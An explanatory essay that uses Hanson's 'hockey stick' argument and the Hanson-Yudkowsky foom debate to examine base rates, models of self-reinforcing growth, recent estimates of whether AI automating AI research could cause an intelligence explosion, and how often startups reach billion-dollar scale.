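# How rarely small ventures grow a thousandfold, and what that says about hockey-stick forecasts

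## The argument and the exchange it came from

A hockey-stick forecast is named for the shape of its graph, which stays low for a while and then rises very steeply. The business plans of the dot-com boom made such forecasts notorious, and by 2005 a magazine guide to pitching investors was warning founders that offering one would only hurt their credibility. In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson turned investors' distrust of these forecasts into a general argument about explosive growth in a short blog post, "Beware Hockey Stick Plans". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post along with the online dispute that prompted it.

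Hanson asks the reader to imagine a business that wants a million dollars from investors. Its founders have studied many mathematical models of demand for their product, with varied structures and parameter values. They assume only that demand never shrinks and never exceeds world output. Almost all the models are either slow or fast. In the slow ones, demand grows much more slowly than the interest rate, and the investors lose most of their million. In the fast ones, demand grows much faster than the interest rate, and profits soon reach billions. The founders conclude that the venture is a great investment even if the chance that the true model is a fast one is only 0.1%.

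If "billions" means $2 billion, a 0.1% chance of it is worth $2 million on average, twice the stake, even though the investors lose 999 times out of 1,000. That arithmetic is correct, but if the chance is 0.01%, the average payoff drops to $200,000 and the investors should expect to lose four-fifths of their money. They break even at a chance of one in 2,000, and the demand models don't show which side of that the venture is on. The founders have no evidence for the 0.1%. It sounds cautious because about half of the models are fast and 0.1% is five hundred times smaller than a half, but it could still be far too high.

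### What Hanson was answering

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. His opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a researcher at the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked on how an AI might safely improve itself. In November and December 2008 they argued on their shared blog about whether there would be a hard takeoff, in which an AI system goes from modest to overwhelming ability within days, weeks or months. Their slang for this was "foom".

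In the first post of the debate, on 12 November, Hanson described UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to spend millions on a set of tools for improving one another, keep the improvements to itself, and then expand suddenly to dominate most industries. Hanson noted that with gains that large, even a very tiny probability of success might tempt an investor. The investor would still need some reason to think the company had even that chance. Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he had foreseen a great deal about computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

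The immediate target of the hockey-stick post was Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff", published a few days earlier. Yudkowsky argued that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, progress should either peter out or explode, because a steady pace in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A reader objected that someone who gives up on quantitative prediction cannot also rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that even if nobody can plot an asteroid's exact path, one can still work out how small a "keyhole" in space it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. In the same way, he wrote, "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole", and he thought the prediction was not so radical when put like that. Hanson opened his post by quoting this passage, and he parodied it with founders who have slow models, fast models and almost nothing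 in between.

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the keyhole in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, five days after Hanson's post. He tells of a man who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, since either he would win or he wouldn't. The man treated "win" and "not win" as equally large, though one covers a single combination of balls and the other covers millions. Yudkowsky thought that people who expect an AI to develop over months or years make the same mistake about time. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and 10<sup>19</sup> in more than a century. On a scale from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, the range between a week and a century is a narrow target. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument.

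The lottery player is also an odd example for his side to choose, because the player, much like Hanson's founders, divides the possibilities into two groups and infers a probability from that division. Yudkowsky would fix this by dividing the possibilities more finely, on a logarithmic scale of time, but somebody still has to justify that scale. Hanson would instead count what has happened.

### The premises and the exception

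Hanson's case against the founders takes up only a few sentences. Laid out as premises, it runs:

1. Very few million-dollar investments have ever produced billions in profits.
2. Nations can have very complex dynamics, especially as parts of larger economies, but few ever grow a thousandfold or go through long stretches of accelerating growth.
3. The same holds for species, which live in ecosystems just as complex.
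4. The universe is vast and silent, which suggests that explosive growth is rare there too.

Hanson infers from these four premises that people are right to be sceptical of hockey-stick forecasts, even if such forecasts "in some sense occupy half of an abstract model space". The first premise bears directly on the founders' pitch. The other three give reasons for doubt that don't depend on anything peculiar to start-ups, such as salesmanship. But they are analogies, and a reader who thinks an AI project has little in common with a nation or a species will give them little weight.

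Hanson also argues that self-reinforcing growth is common and has not usually produced an explosion. Growth theory includes many cases where one kind of growth makes another easier. More people means more inventors, cheaper transport lets industries serve larger regions and gain from scale, and tougher equipment opens up new places to farm and mine. Having such a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that growth will explode. Hanson adds that new ventures rarely lack a coherent story to justify their forecasts. If the failures had stories as good as the successes, an investor can learn almost nothing from the quality of the story.

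Hanson himself raises quite a large exception, and he never argued that growth will stay as it is. The strongest evidence that growth can accelerate for more than a short while is human history, in which growth has sped up overall. He reads that record as three sudden jumps with steadier growth between them, so he expects any future speed-up to be another jump, probably shared by the whole world and not confined to one project.

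The two men disagreed less starkly than the word "foom" suggests. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that early in the debate Hanson put the odds at under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 10%. In a comment on the lottery post, Hanson repeated that even a 1% risk of this kind is serious. So he accepted multiplying a small chance by an enormous stake, but objected to where the small chance comes from. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored both men's side predictions about fifteen years later, puts Hanson a little ahead, but those predictions concern how AI gets built and do not test the hockey-stick argument.

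### Two ways to forecast, and Yudkowsky's reply

The two forecasting methods at odds here are called the inside view and the outside view. An inside view is a forecast based on how the case at hand works, and an outside view is one based on the record of similar cases. Those cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred among them over a stated period. In an example from LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, someone who can do 20% of a project in a day expects to finish in five days. But if that person has finished every earlier project just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, the outside-view forecast is thirty days.

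The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers are too optimistic because they tend to treat each problem as unique, anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, and neglect past statistics. Hanson's founders do the same, although they use better mathematics than most decision makers.

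A forecast starts from a base rate, and details of the case can then change it. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. The forecaster starts with the average for women in her city, then raises the guess on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) recommend that investors do the same, treating the base rate as an initial belief to hold lightly and revise as data come in. But Kahneman says the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

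Yudkowsky accepted much of this. Two weeks before the hockey-stick post, he had written that the outside view does better when the cases have similar causes and people tend to be wildly optimistic, and start-ups fit that description. But he thought it failed for unprecedented things, because people then just argue about which past cases count as similar. (Rationalist bloggers call this "reference class tennis", a term Scott Alexander applies to a later round of the same dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.) For new things, Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and draw only loose, qualitative conclusions.

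Yudkowsky replied directly to Hanson in the comments under the post. He conceded that the vast majority of AIs won't follow a hockey stick, and that a good AI design seems harder to come by than Microsoft's business plan. But he argued that some companies do create enormous demand. Microsoft and Google exist, so diminishing returns don't stop every firm, even if dot-com founders made silly claims. He also gave a reason for not classing AI with ventures. Firms and economies slow down because of poor incentives, the difficulty of running large organisations, regulation and taxes, and he saw no reason why a single mind should suffer from these. He thought an AI that does its own research would also change the shape of the curve, much as an investor's wealth grows differently once the investor reinvests the interest on a bond instead of spending it.

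Hanson answered, "I'm not saying nothing ever explodes". He argued that finding a model with an explosion in it is only weak evidence that the explosion will happen. He also suggested that returns diminish because people make the easiest improvements first, a cause that has nothing to do with taxes or organisations. A mind looking for ways to improve itself would presumably do the same. In his closing post he added that anyone can get runaway growth on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving everything else out. For runaway growth to happen in reality, the loop has to be much stronger than everything that damps it.

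The examples of Microsoft and Google don't refute Hanson's claim, because he had said "few", not "none". The argument about causes is better, because if an AI really lacks the things that hold firms back, the record of firms is the wrong evidence to use. But this is a claim about how strongly growth is held back, and neither man had measured that.

### What a base rate has to specify

Hanson's premises are less definite than they look, because the frequency of thousandfold growth depends on which firms are counted. Every giant company was once small, as was every abundant species, so such growth seems universal among today's giants. It is rare among all the small firms that ever opened. An investor has to choose before knowing the winners, so only the count of all small firms gives a relevant base rate.

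The word "ever" causes trouble too. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings, and almost anything that keeps growing will manage ten doublings eventually.

| Time allowed for a thousandfold rise | Constant yearly growth needed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 298% | 6 months |
| 10 years | 100% | 1 year |
| 20 years | 41% | 2 years |
| 50 years | 15% | 5 years |
| 100 years | 7% | 10 years |
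| 250 years | 2.8% | 25 years |

An economy that grows 2.8% a year is a thousand times larger after 250 years, though nobody would call that growth a hockey stick. A base rate for "thousandfold growth" with no time limit would group that economy with a start-up that grew as much in five years.

The starting point and the unit also matter. A shop with first-year sales of $10,000 has grown a thousandfold when its annual sales reach $10 million, which is unremarkable, while a firm that starts at $1 billion would have to reach $1 trillion. A nation's growth can be measured by its population, total output or output per person. For a species, the count could cover the whole population or a single colony. For example, a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes can have a thousand descendants in under four hours without the species becoming more common.

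The premise about nations and species also conflates the amount of growth with its shape. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. In accelerating growth, the percentage rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. Ten doublings of a year each take ten years, but if the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all ten take about six and a half. Growth can be large without accelerating, as in every row of the table, which reaches a thousandfold at a constant rate. An economy whose growth rate climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over a century does accelerate, but it ends up only about four and a half times larger. A hockey-stick graph is not enough to show acceleration, because plain exponential growth has the same look on an ordinary scale. Its first five doublings go from 1 to 32, and the next five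 go from 32 to 1,024.

For ventures, we also have to decide which amount of money to measure. Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. A company's value is what buyers would pay for all of it, which can far exceed its profit. For example, PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) describes a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was still spending more cash than it brought in. An investor's return can also differ from the growth in the company's value, because issuing new shares can reduce the investor's percentage holding. Suppose $1 million buys 10% of a company, later share issues cut the holding to 5%, and the company then sells for $2 billion. The company's value has risen two hundredfold, from $10 million to $2 billion, while the investor receives $100 million, a hundred times the original investment.

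Hanson's founders switch between these quantities. Their models describe demand, which is close to revenue, but they promise profits, and they compare those profits with the amount invested as though the investors would collect every dollar. If the $1 million buys only a tenth of the company, the 0.1% chance of $2 billion is worth $200,000 to the investors, so the investment loses money on average even if the founders' odds are right.

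Hanson doesn't put a number on "very few". If one in every 1,000 investments of a million dollars had returned $2 billion, "very few" would still be a fair description, and the founders' 0.1% would be exactly right. To refute the founders, someone would have to look at all the million-dollar investments made in some period, including the failures, and find that fewer than one in 2,000 paid off on that scale.

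## Why models of self-reinforcing growth predict either stagnation or explosion

Hanson's founders found that nearly all their demand models were either slow or fast, and Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode. One short equation produces both results. Let y be the size of anything that helps itself to grow, such as a population, an economy or the ability of an AI system, and suppose that

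dy/dt = a·y<sup>k</sup>

The left side is how much y gains per year. The constant a scales that gain, and the exponent k determines how strongly it depends on y. At k = 1, doubling y doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. If k is below 1, doubling y less than doubles the gain, so the percentage rate falls as y grows. If k is above 1, the gain more than doubles and the percentage rate rises.

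Adding up all the small gains from a starting size y<sub>0</sub> gives, for every k except 1,

y<sup>1−k</sup> = y<sub>0</sub><sup>1−k</sup> + (1 − k)·a·t

and for k = 1 it gives y = y<sub>0</sub>·e<sup>at</sup>, which is exponential growth. In the table below, all three cases start at y = 1 with a = 0.1, so each begins by growing at a rate of 10% a year.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
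| Size after t years | (1 + 0.05t)<sup>2</sup> | e<sup>0.1t</sup> | 1/(1 − 0.05t)<sup>2</sup> |
| First doubling takes | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Second doubling takes | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Third doubling takes | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Thousandfold after | 612 years | 69 years | 19.4 years |
| Infinite after | never | never | 20 years |

The infinite date follows from the solution. For k above 1, the left side is the same as 1/y<sup>k−1</sup>, which shrinks as y grows and could reach zero only if y were infinite. The right side falls steadily and does reach zero, at

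t* = 1 / ((k − 1)·g)

where g is the starting growth rate. With k = 1.5 and g = 10%, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.1), or 20 years. Adding up the doublings gives the same date. Each takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 20 years. This is hyperbolic growth.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) assumes that something missing from the equation must have taken over by the date the equation reaches infinity. "Stagnation" is also a little strong for k below 1. At k = 0.5, growth never stops, and the quantity grows a thousandfold in six centuries.

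### How narrow the keyhole is

If growth is proportional to size raised to the power k, the percentage growth rate changes by a factor of 1,000<sup>k−1</sup> over a thousandfold rise. At k = 1.5 the rate ends up about 32 times higher than it began, and at k = 0.5 about 32 times lower. It stays within a factor of two of its starting value only if k lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Yudkowsky thought an AI would fall outside this narrow range.

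But the range of k that keeps growth roughly steady depends on how far the growth has to go and how steady it has to be. If we allow the growth rate to rise or fall tenfold on the way to a thousandfold increase, k can lie anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33, which is a fairly wide range. For a billionfold increase, the same allowance narrows the range to 0.89 to 1.11. A k above 1 can also take a long time to matter. Starting from growth of 10% a year, the model reaches infinity after a century if k = 1.1 and after a thousand years if k = 1.01.

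The pace constant a also matters. If an AI's ability doubled every hour, anyone watching would call its growth an explosion, even though k would be exactly 1.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. This multiplication factor is different from the exponent k, and any factor above 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. The doubling was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

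The pile also shows how a system can end up in the narrow keyhole between stagnation and explosion. It was within a tenth of a percent of the critical value because Fermi's team was pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. Unlike Yudkowsky's asteroid, which nobody steers, an AI project has developers who might slow it down if they could see what was happening.

### From "most models" to a probability

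Even if nearly all values of k lead to stagnation or explosion, we can't infer how likely an explosion is, because that probability depends on how the modeller lists the models.

Someone who knows nothing about k might treat every value from 0 to 2 as equally likely, which gives a 50% chance that k exceeds 1 and growth explodes. A colleague might instead split the feedback into two links, in which better AI improves research and better research improves AI, and multiply their strengths to get k. If each strength is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance of explosion drops to 40%. With three links it drops to 34%, even though neither person has learned anything about AI.

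The choice of units causes the same trouble. If y grows with k = 1.5, then the square of y grows with k = 1.25, though the process is the same. Taking a logarithm can change k even more. Ord points out that chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo, the standard rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, which have grown exponentially. The same history therefore gives k = 0 on one scale and k = 1 on the other. Chess at least has an agreed scale, whereas intelligence in general does not.

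The split between stagnation and explosion also comes partly from modeling growth as a power of y, which economists do because it's convenient. If growth follows y<sup>k</sup>, anything faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord replaces y<sup>k</sup> with y·log(y), and y then grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

Real systems also run into limits that the equation leaves out. If the k = 1.5 process in the table can't get beyond four times its starting size, the explosion amounts to two doublings in about ten years. Ord thinks another limit is particularly likely for AI systems, which improve in rounds because each successor takes time to design, train and test. However large the gain per round, the total can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the rounds shrink towards zero length, and Ord doubts that they can. On this view, growth climbs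 from a steady human-speed rate to a much faster machine-speed rate, holds there for a while, and then levels off. That looks rather like the sudden jumps between steady growth rates that Hanson expects.

None of this makes an explosion unlikely, because the same reasoning applies to a list of many models in which growth fizzles. Ord also warns that AI research at ten times its present speed would be dangerous even if its curve kept the same shape.

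### Yudkowsky's appeal to evolution

Yudkowsky thought his argument rested on historical evidence, not on a count of models. In another 2008 post, quoted on the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, he said he was inclined to call the curves needed for growth between stagnation and explosion "ruled out by observed history to date", apart from a few small loopholes. His 2013 paper sets out the evidence.

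Yudkowsky begins by listing processes with very different curves. A chess program needs its computing power multiplied for each fixed gain in rating. Intel has spent exponentially more on research and has got exponentially better chips. Better software can also replace hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, and a later program reached about 3,200 on 2.4 billion. He argues that each curve describes a particular cause and wasn't drawn at random, so showing that one type of curve is more common than another is no use. If he is right, this counts against Hanson's tally of firms and nations as much as against any tally of models.

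He relies most on evidence from human evolution. *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If extra intelligence had brought smaller and smaller benefits, natural selection should have favored using that energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. And if each gain had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with us by now.

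He then "folds in" the curve. Natural selection acted on hominid brains with fairly constant pressure, and better brains did not make selection more effective. An AI that redesigns itself would get better at redesigning as it improved. So if constant pressure brought steady gains in brains, the AI's gains should accelerate.

Yudkowsky judges that hominid intelligence rose linearly with accumulated selection, or somewhat faster. Suppose that an AI's push to improve itself is proportional to its intelligence. If its intelligence rises linearly with the total push, the equation has k = 1, which gives exponential growth, in the middle of the narrow range between stagnation and explosion. If intelligence rises as the square of the total push, k is 1.5. His reading of the fossil record therefore supports a k of 1 or more. If the true value is close to 1, a takeoff within days has to come from a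 fast pace and not from the shape of the curve. He does argue for a fast pace, because computer chips run through their steps millions of times faster than neurons fire.

The reading is shaky because it rests on one lineage and a few fossils, with no scale for measuring intelligence, and he concedes that it is hard to quantify. Selection might have concentrated increasingly on brains as hominids came to compete by thinking, though he replies that the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain and not like a new organ. He also allows that we could only observe a planet where intelligence evolved, and that what was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers.

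His paper also contains evidence for the other side. He thinks the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He blames this mainly on bureaucracy and poor communication, though he admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. Hanson's point that easy discoveries come first would also explain it.

Yudkowsky proposes a more formal test, which is to write down a space of possible curves, discard those that conflict with history, and average over the rest. This would clearly improve on counting models, but the surviving curves would still need weights, so it would only reduce the problem of how to list them.

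He also uses something very like a base rate. Every so often an AI system combines intelligence and computing power in a way no earlier system has, and no such advance has yet set off an explosion. He therefore thinks the next one has much less than a 50% chance of doing so, but that the chance of at least one doing so over the following decades is much higher.

### The economic version

Economists write the same feedback with separate terms for ideas and for the people who find them. Most recent papers on AI research start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

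dA/dt = δ·L<sup>λ</sup>·A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive they are. The exponent λ is how much extra researchers help, and Jones takes it to be at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, this is the earlier equation with k = 1 − β, so progress slows. Progress can hold steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

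This explains how an economy can grow at a steady rate for a century without k happening to have exactly the right value. The growth comes from a rising number of researchers, which offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Yudkowsky's keyhole argument assumes that a system's growth is driven only by its own output, which has not been true of modern economies.

Economic growth may have reinforced itself more in the past, when higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Some economists fit models of this loop to the long record of world growth. The loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a society can use its output to build computers, and those computers could do the research.

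In a standard model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by about 26%. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling them doubles output. If the extra machine researchers also find ideas that add 10%, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.2, which gives a rough estimate for k of 1.14.

Tom Davidson analysed this loop in a 2021 report on explosive growth for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he gave a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100. The probability of that growth must be lower, since the economy could grow more slowly even with human-level AI. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. They considered nine objections, including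 regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

### Estimates for AI software

Since 2025, much of this work has focused on AI software, where the feedback could be fastest. Chip factories take years to build, but a developer can use a better AI model for research almost immediately. The question is whether software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration while the stock of computers stays fixed.

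If AI does all the research, the number of researchers, L, is the computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, A. Doubling A therefore doubles L. Jones's equation then gives k = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort and write it r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than enough extra AI labour to supply the next doubling.

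*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Across three branches of AI research, their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three excludes values below 1, where growth fizzles out.

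Chan and colleagues average the central values and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. About two months later, the equation predicts infinite software quality, and Chan and colleagues say it must break down before then.

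The average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which Jones's model doesn't allow. If we cap λ at 1 and keep the same ratio r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The model still predicts an explosion, but the date is less certain than it looks.

In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research organisation Forethought, estimated how large such a speed-up would be once AI could fully automate AI research. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years' at about 20%.

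*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that a single measure of software quality treats enough copies of a weak researcher as equal to a brilliant one. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research that each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, research still waits for humans to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. For growth to become explosive, the returns to each must therefore exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

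When Tadepalli draws values at random from the uncertainty in each input, 49% of the draws produce an explosion. That is close to the result for Hanson's founders, who had fast growth in half of their model space. Tadepalli's draws do come from data on AI progress, while the founders' came from whatever they could imagine. But published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The 49% therefore largely reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress.

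### Bottlenecks and the replies to them

A high r is not enough if research also depends on something that AI can't supply. Tasks that only humans can do are the most familiar example. In Tadepalli's model, even with unlimited computing power, automating half of all research tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, and automating 90% at most about 370-fold. Those ceilings assume that extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. If extra work can't compensate at all, the ceilings fall to twofold and tenfold. The reply is that the ceiling keeps rising as AI learns more tasks. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that it is probably rising fast enough, though nobody knows which tasks will take longest to automate.

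Computing power may be a harder limit, because researchers need it to run experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, since they reduce the computing power needed for both in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and they may get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems fair, because whether an explosion is possible depends on whether experiments have to grow that way.

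Training data could also run short. After 2028, the internet is on course to have too little text to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This method suits AI research fairly well because an AI can quickly test changes to its own code, but it suits biology less because many tests have to happen in a laboratory.

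Waiting time also matters, because the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord's argument about rounds applies to them directly. If every round takes three months and doubles an AI's ability, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite, though ability still increases sixteenfold a year. Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how far that can go.

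The estimates of r come from years in which computing power was growing very fast. Some software advances pay off only on larger computers, so the true r would be lower than estimated if the stock of computers were fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which makes them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers, which could bias their estimate of r in either direction.

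### What the feedback looks like in 2026

AI does much more of the work of building AI than it did a year or two ago. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate how much of its research and development Claude was doing with only high-level human supervision. The estimated share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

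AI systems can also handle longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published in November 2026, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Older estimates put the doubling time at four to seven months, so growth has sped up.

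Public benchmarks and time horizons don't measure how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about public benchmarks and argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show the size of the effect. A longer time horizon could come from larger computers and more human effort. Ord adds that a system's time horizon could in principle become infinite once it stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even though it might still lack other abilities.

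The share of work that AI leads is hard to interpret too. If people would otherwise have done the 26% that Claude now leads, handing it over lets the same staff get through about 35% more work in total. But some of it may be work nobody would have bothered to do. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) raises the possibility that AI speeds people up more than twentyfold on code only 5% to 20% as valuable as their normal code.

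Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because progress depends on computing power too. The METR note gives a guess that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times. Anthropic has said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. Redwood takes this to mean about 40 times and doesn't believe it. These figures don't all measure quite the same thing, but they differ so much that the same staff survey could be evidence of a loop about to take off or of one that is still weak.

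In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to measure the whole loop. They score AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers if each point added at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. So the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they find that it has been getting stronger.

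They also distinguish narrow from broad ability. An AI could become very good at making AI software more efficient without improving much at other valuable work. In that case, the feedback loop could produce explosive progress inside a laboratory while the wider economy grew much as before.

Even a reading above 15% wouldn't settle whether growth becomes infinite, because the return could fall again as ability rises. Ord shows that the outcome depends on the whole curve, so measuring part of it can't confirm or rule out infinite growth without strong assumptions about the rest. He suggests also watching how the return changes over time and how short each round of improvement can get. He proposes that governments could require AI companies to report how long their rounds take.

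## How often a small venture ends up earning billions

Nobody has published the full record of million-dollar investments needed to test the founders' 0.1% figure. The closest counts are of new firms that reach $100 million in sales, start-ups that reach a value of $1 billion, and venture deals that return many times the amount invested.

### New firms, funded start-ups and Y Combinator

The widest class is all new American businesses with employees. For a Kauffman Foundation paper, *The Constant*, Kedrosky (2013) searched financial databases for US companies that had reached $100 million in yearly revenue and grouped them by founding year, starting with 1980. Each founding year produced between 125 and 250 such companies out of roughly 552,000 new employer firms, or between one in 4,400 and one in 2,200. Private companies' revenues are hard to find, so these figures give only the order of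 magnitude.

Revenue of $100 million is also far short of what Hanson's founders promised. At a 10% profit margin, it yields $10 million a year, a hundredth of $1 billion. Even if every one of these companies counted as a success, the rate would be just below the one in 2,000 that the investors need to break even. But Kedrosky points out that most of the 552,000 businesses were never meant to grow large, so founders who ask for a million dollars could fairly object to the comparison.

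Companies with venture capital are a closer match. Venture capital firms buy shares in the few young companies that they hope will become very valuable. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports that 1,001 American companies first received venture money in 2010. Kedrosky found that 15 to 20 of the technology companies founded in a typical year eventually reach $100 million in revenue. If all of those had venture backing, they would make up 1.5% to 2% of a year's newly funded companies. This estimate is crude, because some technology companies never take venture money and many venture-backed companies are in other industries.

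Investors more often count companies by value. In 2013 Aileen Lee of the venture firm Cowboy Ventures coined "unicorn" for a start-up worth at least $1 billion. In an article reposted by Low (2013), Lee counted 39 unicorns among US software firms started since 2003, or about 0.07% of those with venture backing, which implies about 56,000 start-ups. If only about 1,000 companies a year get their first venture funding, a decade produces 10,000, and 39 unicorns would be about 0.4% of them. Lee's larger total presumably includes many companies that had raised only small sums.

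The number of unicorns then grew sharply. Cowboy Ventures' *Welcome Back to the Unicorn Club, 10 Years Later* counted 532 in 2023 and estimated that they made up less than 1% of venture-backed start-ups. Broe (2025), in *Pulling back the curtain on the magic of Y Combinator*, puts the share at 2.5% for ordinary start-ups that have raised seed money, their first sizeable outside funding. By 2026 there were 1,680 unicorns worldwide (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026, *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker*).

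Part of this growth exists only on paper. In 2023, 93% of the unicorns had neither listed on a stock exchange nor been sold, so their values came from the price that a few investors had paid for new shares. Investors had last priced 60% of them between January 2020 and March 2022, when interest rates were near zero. Cowboy Ventures had trading data for 290 of the companies, and around 40% were trading at prices that valued them below $1 billion. It expected the number of unicorns to fall from 532 to about 350. In 2017, the finance professor Ilya Strebulaev had shown that many unicorns were not really worth $1 billion (Stanford GSB, 2021).

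Even a listed company's value can change quickly. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026) valued SpaceX and the chip maker Cerebras at their share prices on 30 June. By the time it came out, their combined market value had fallen by roughly $687 billion.

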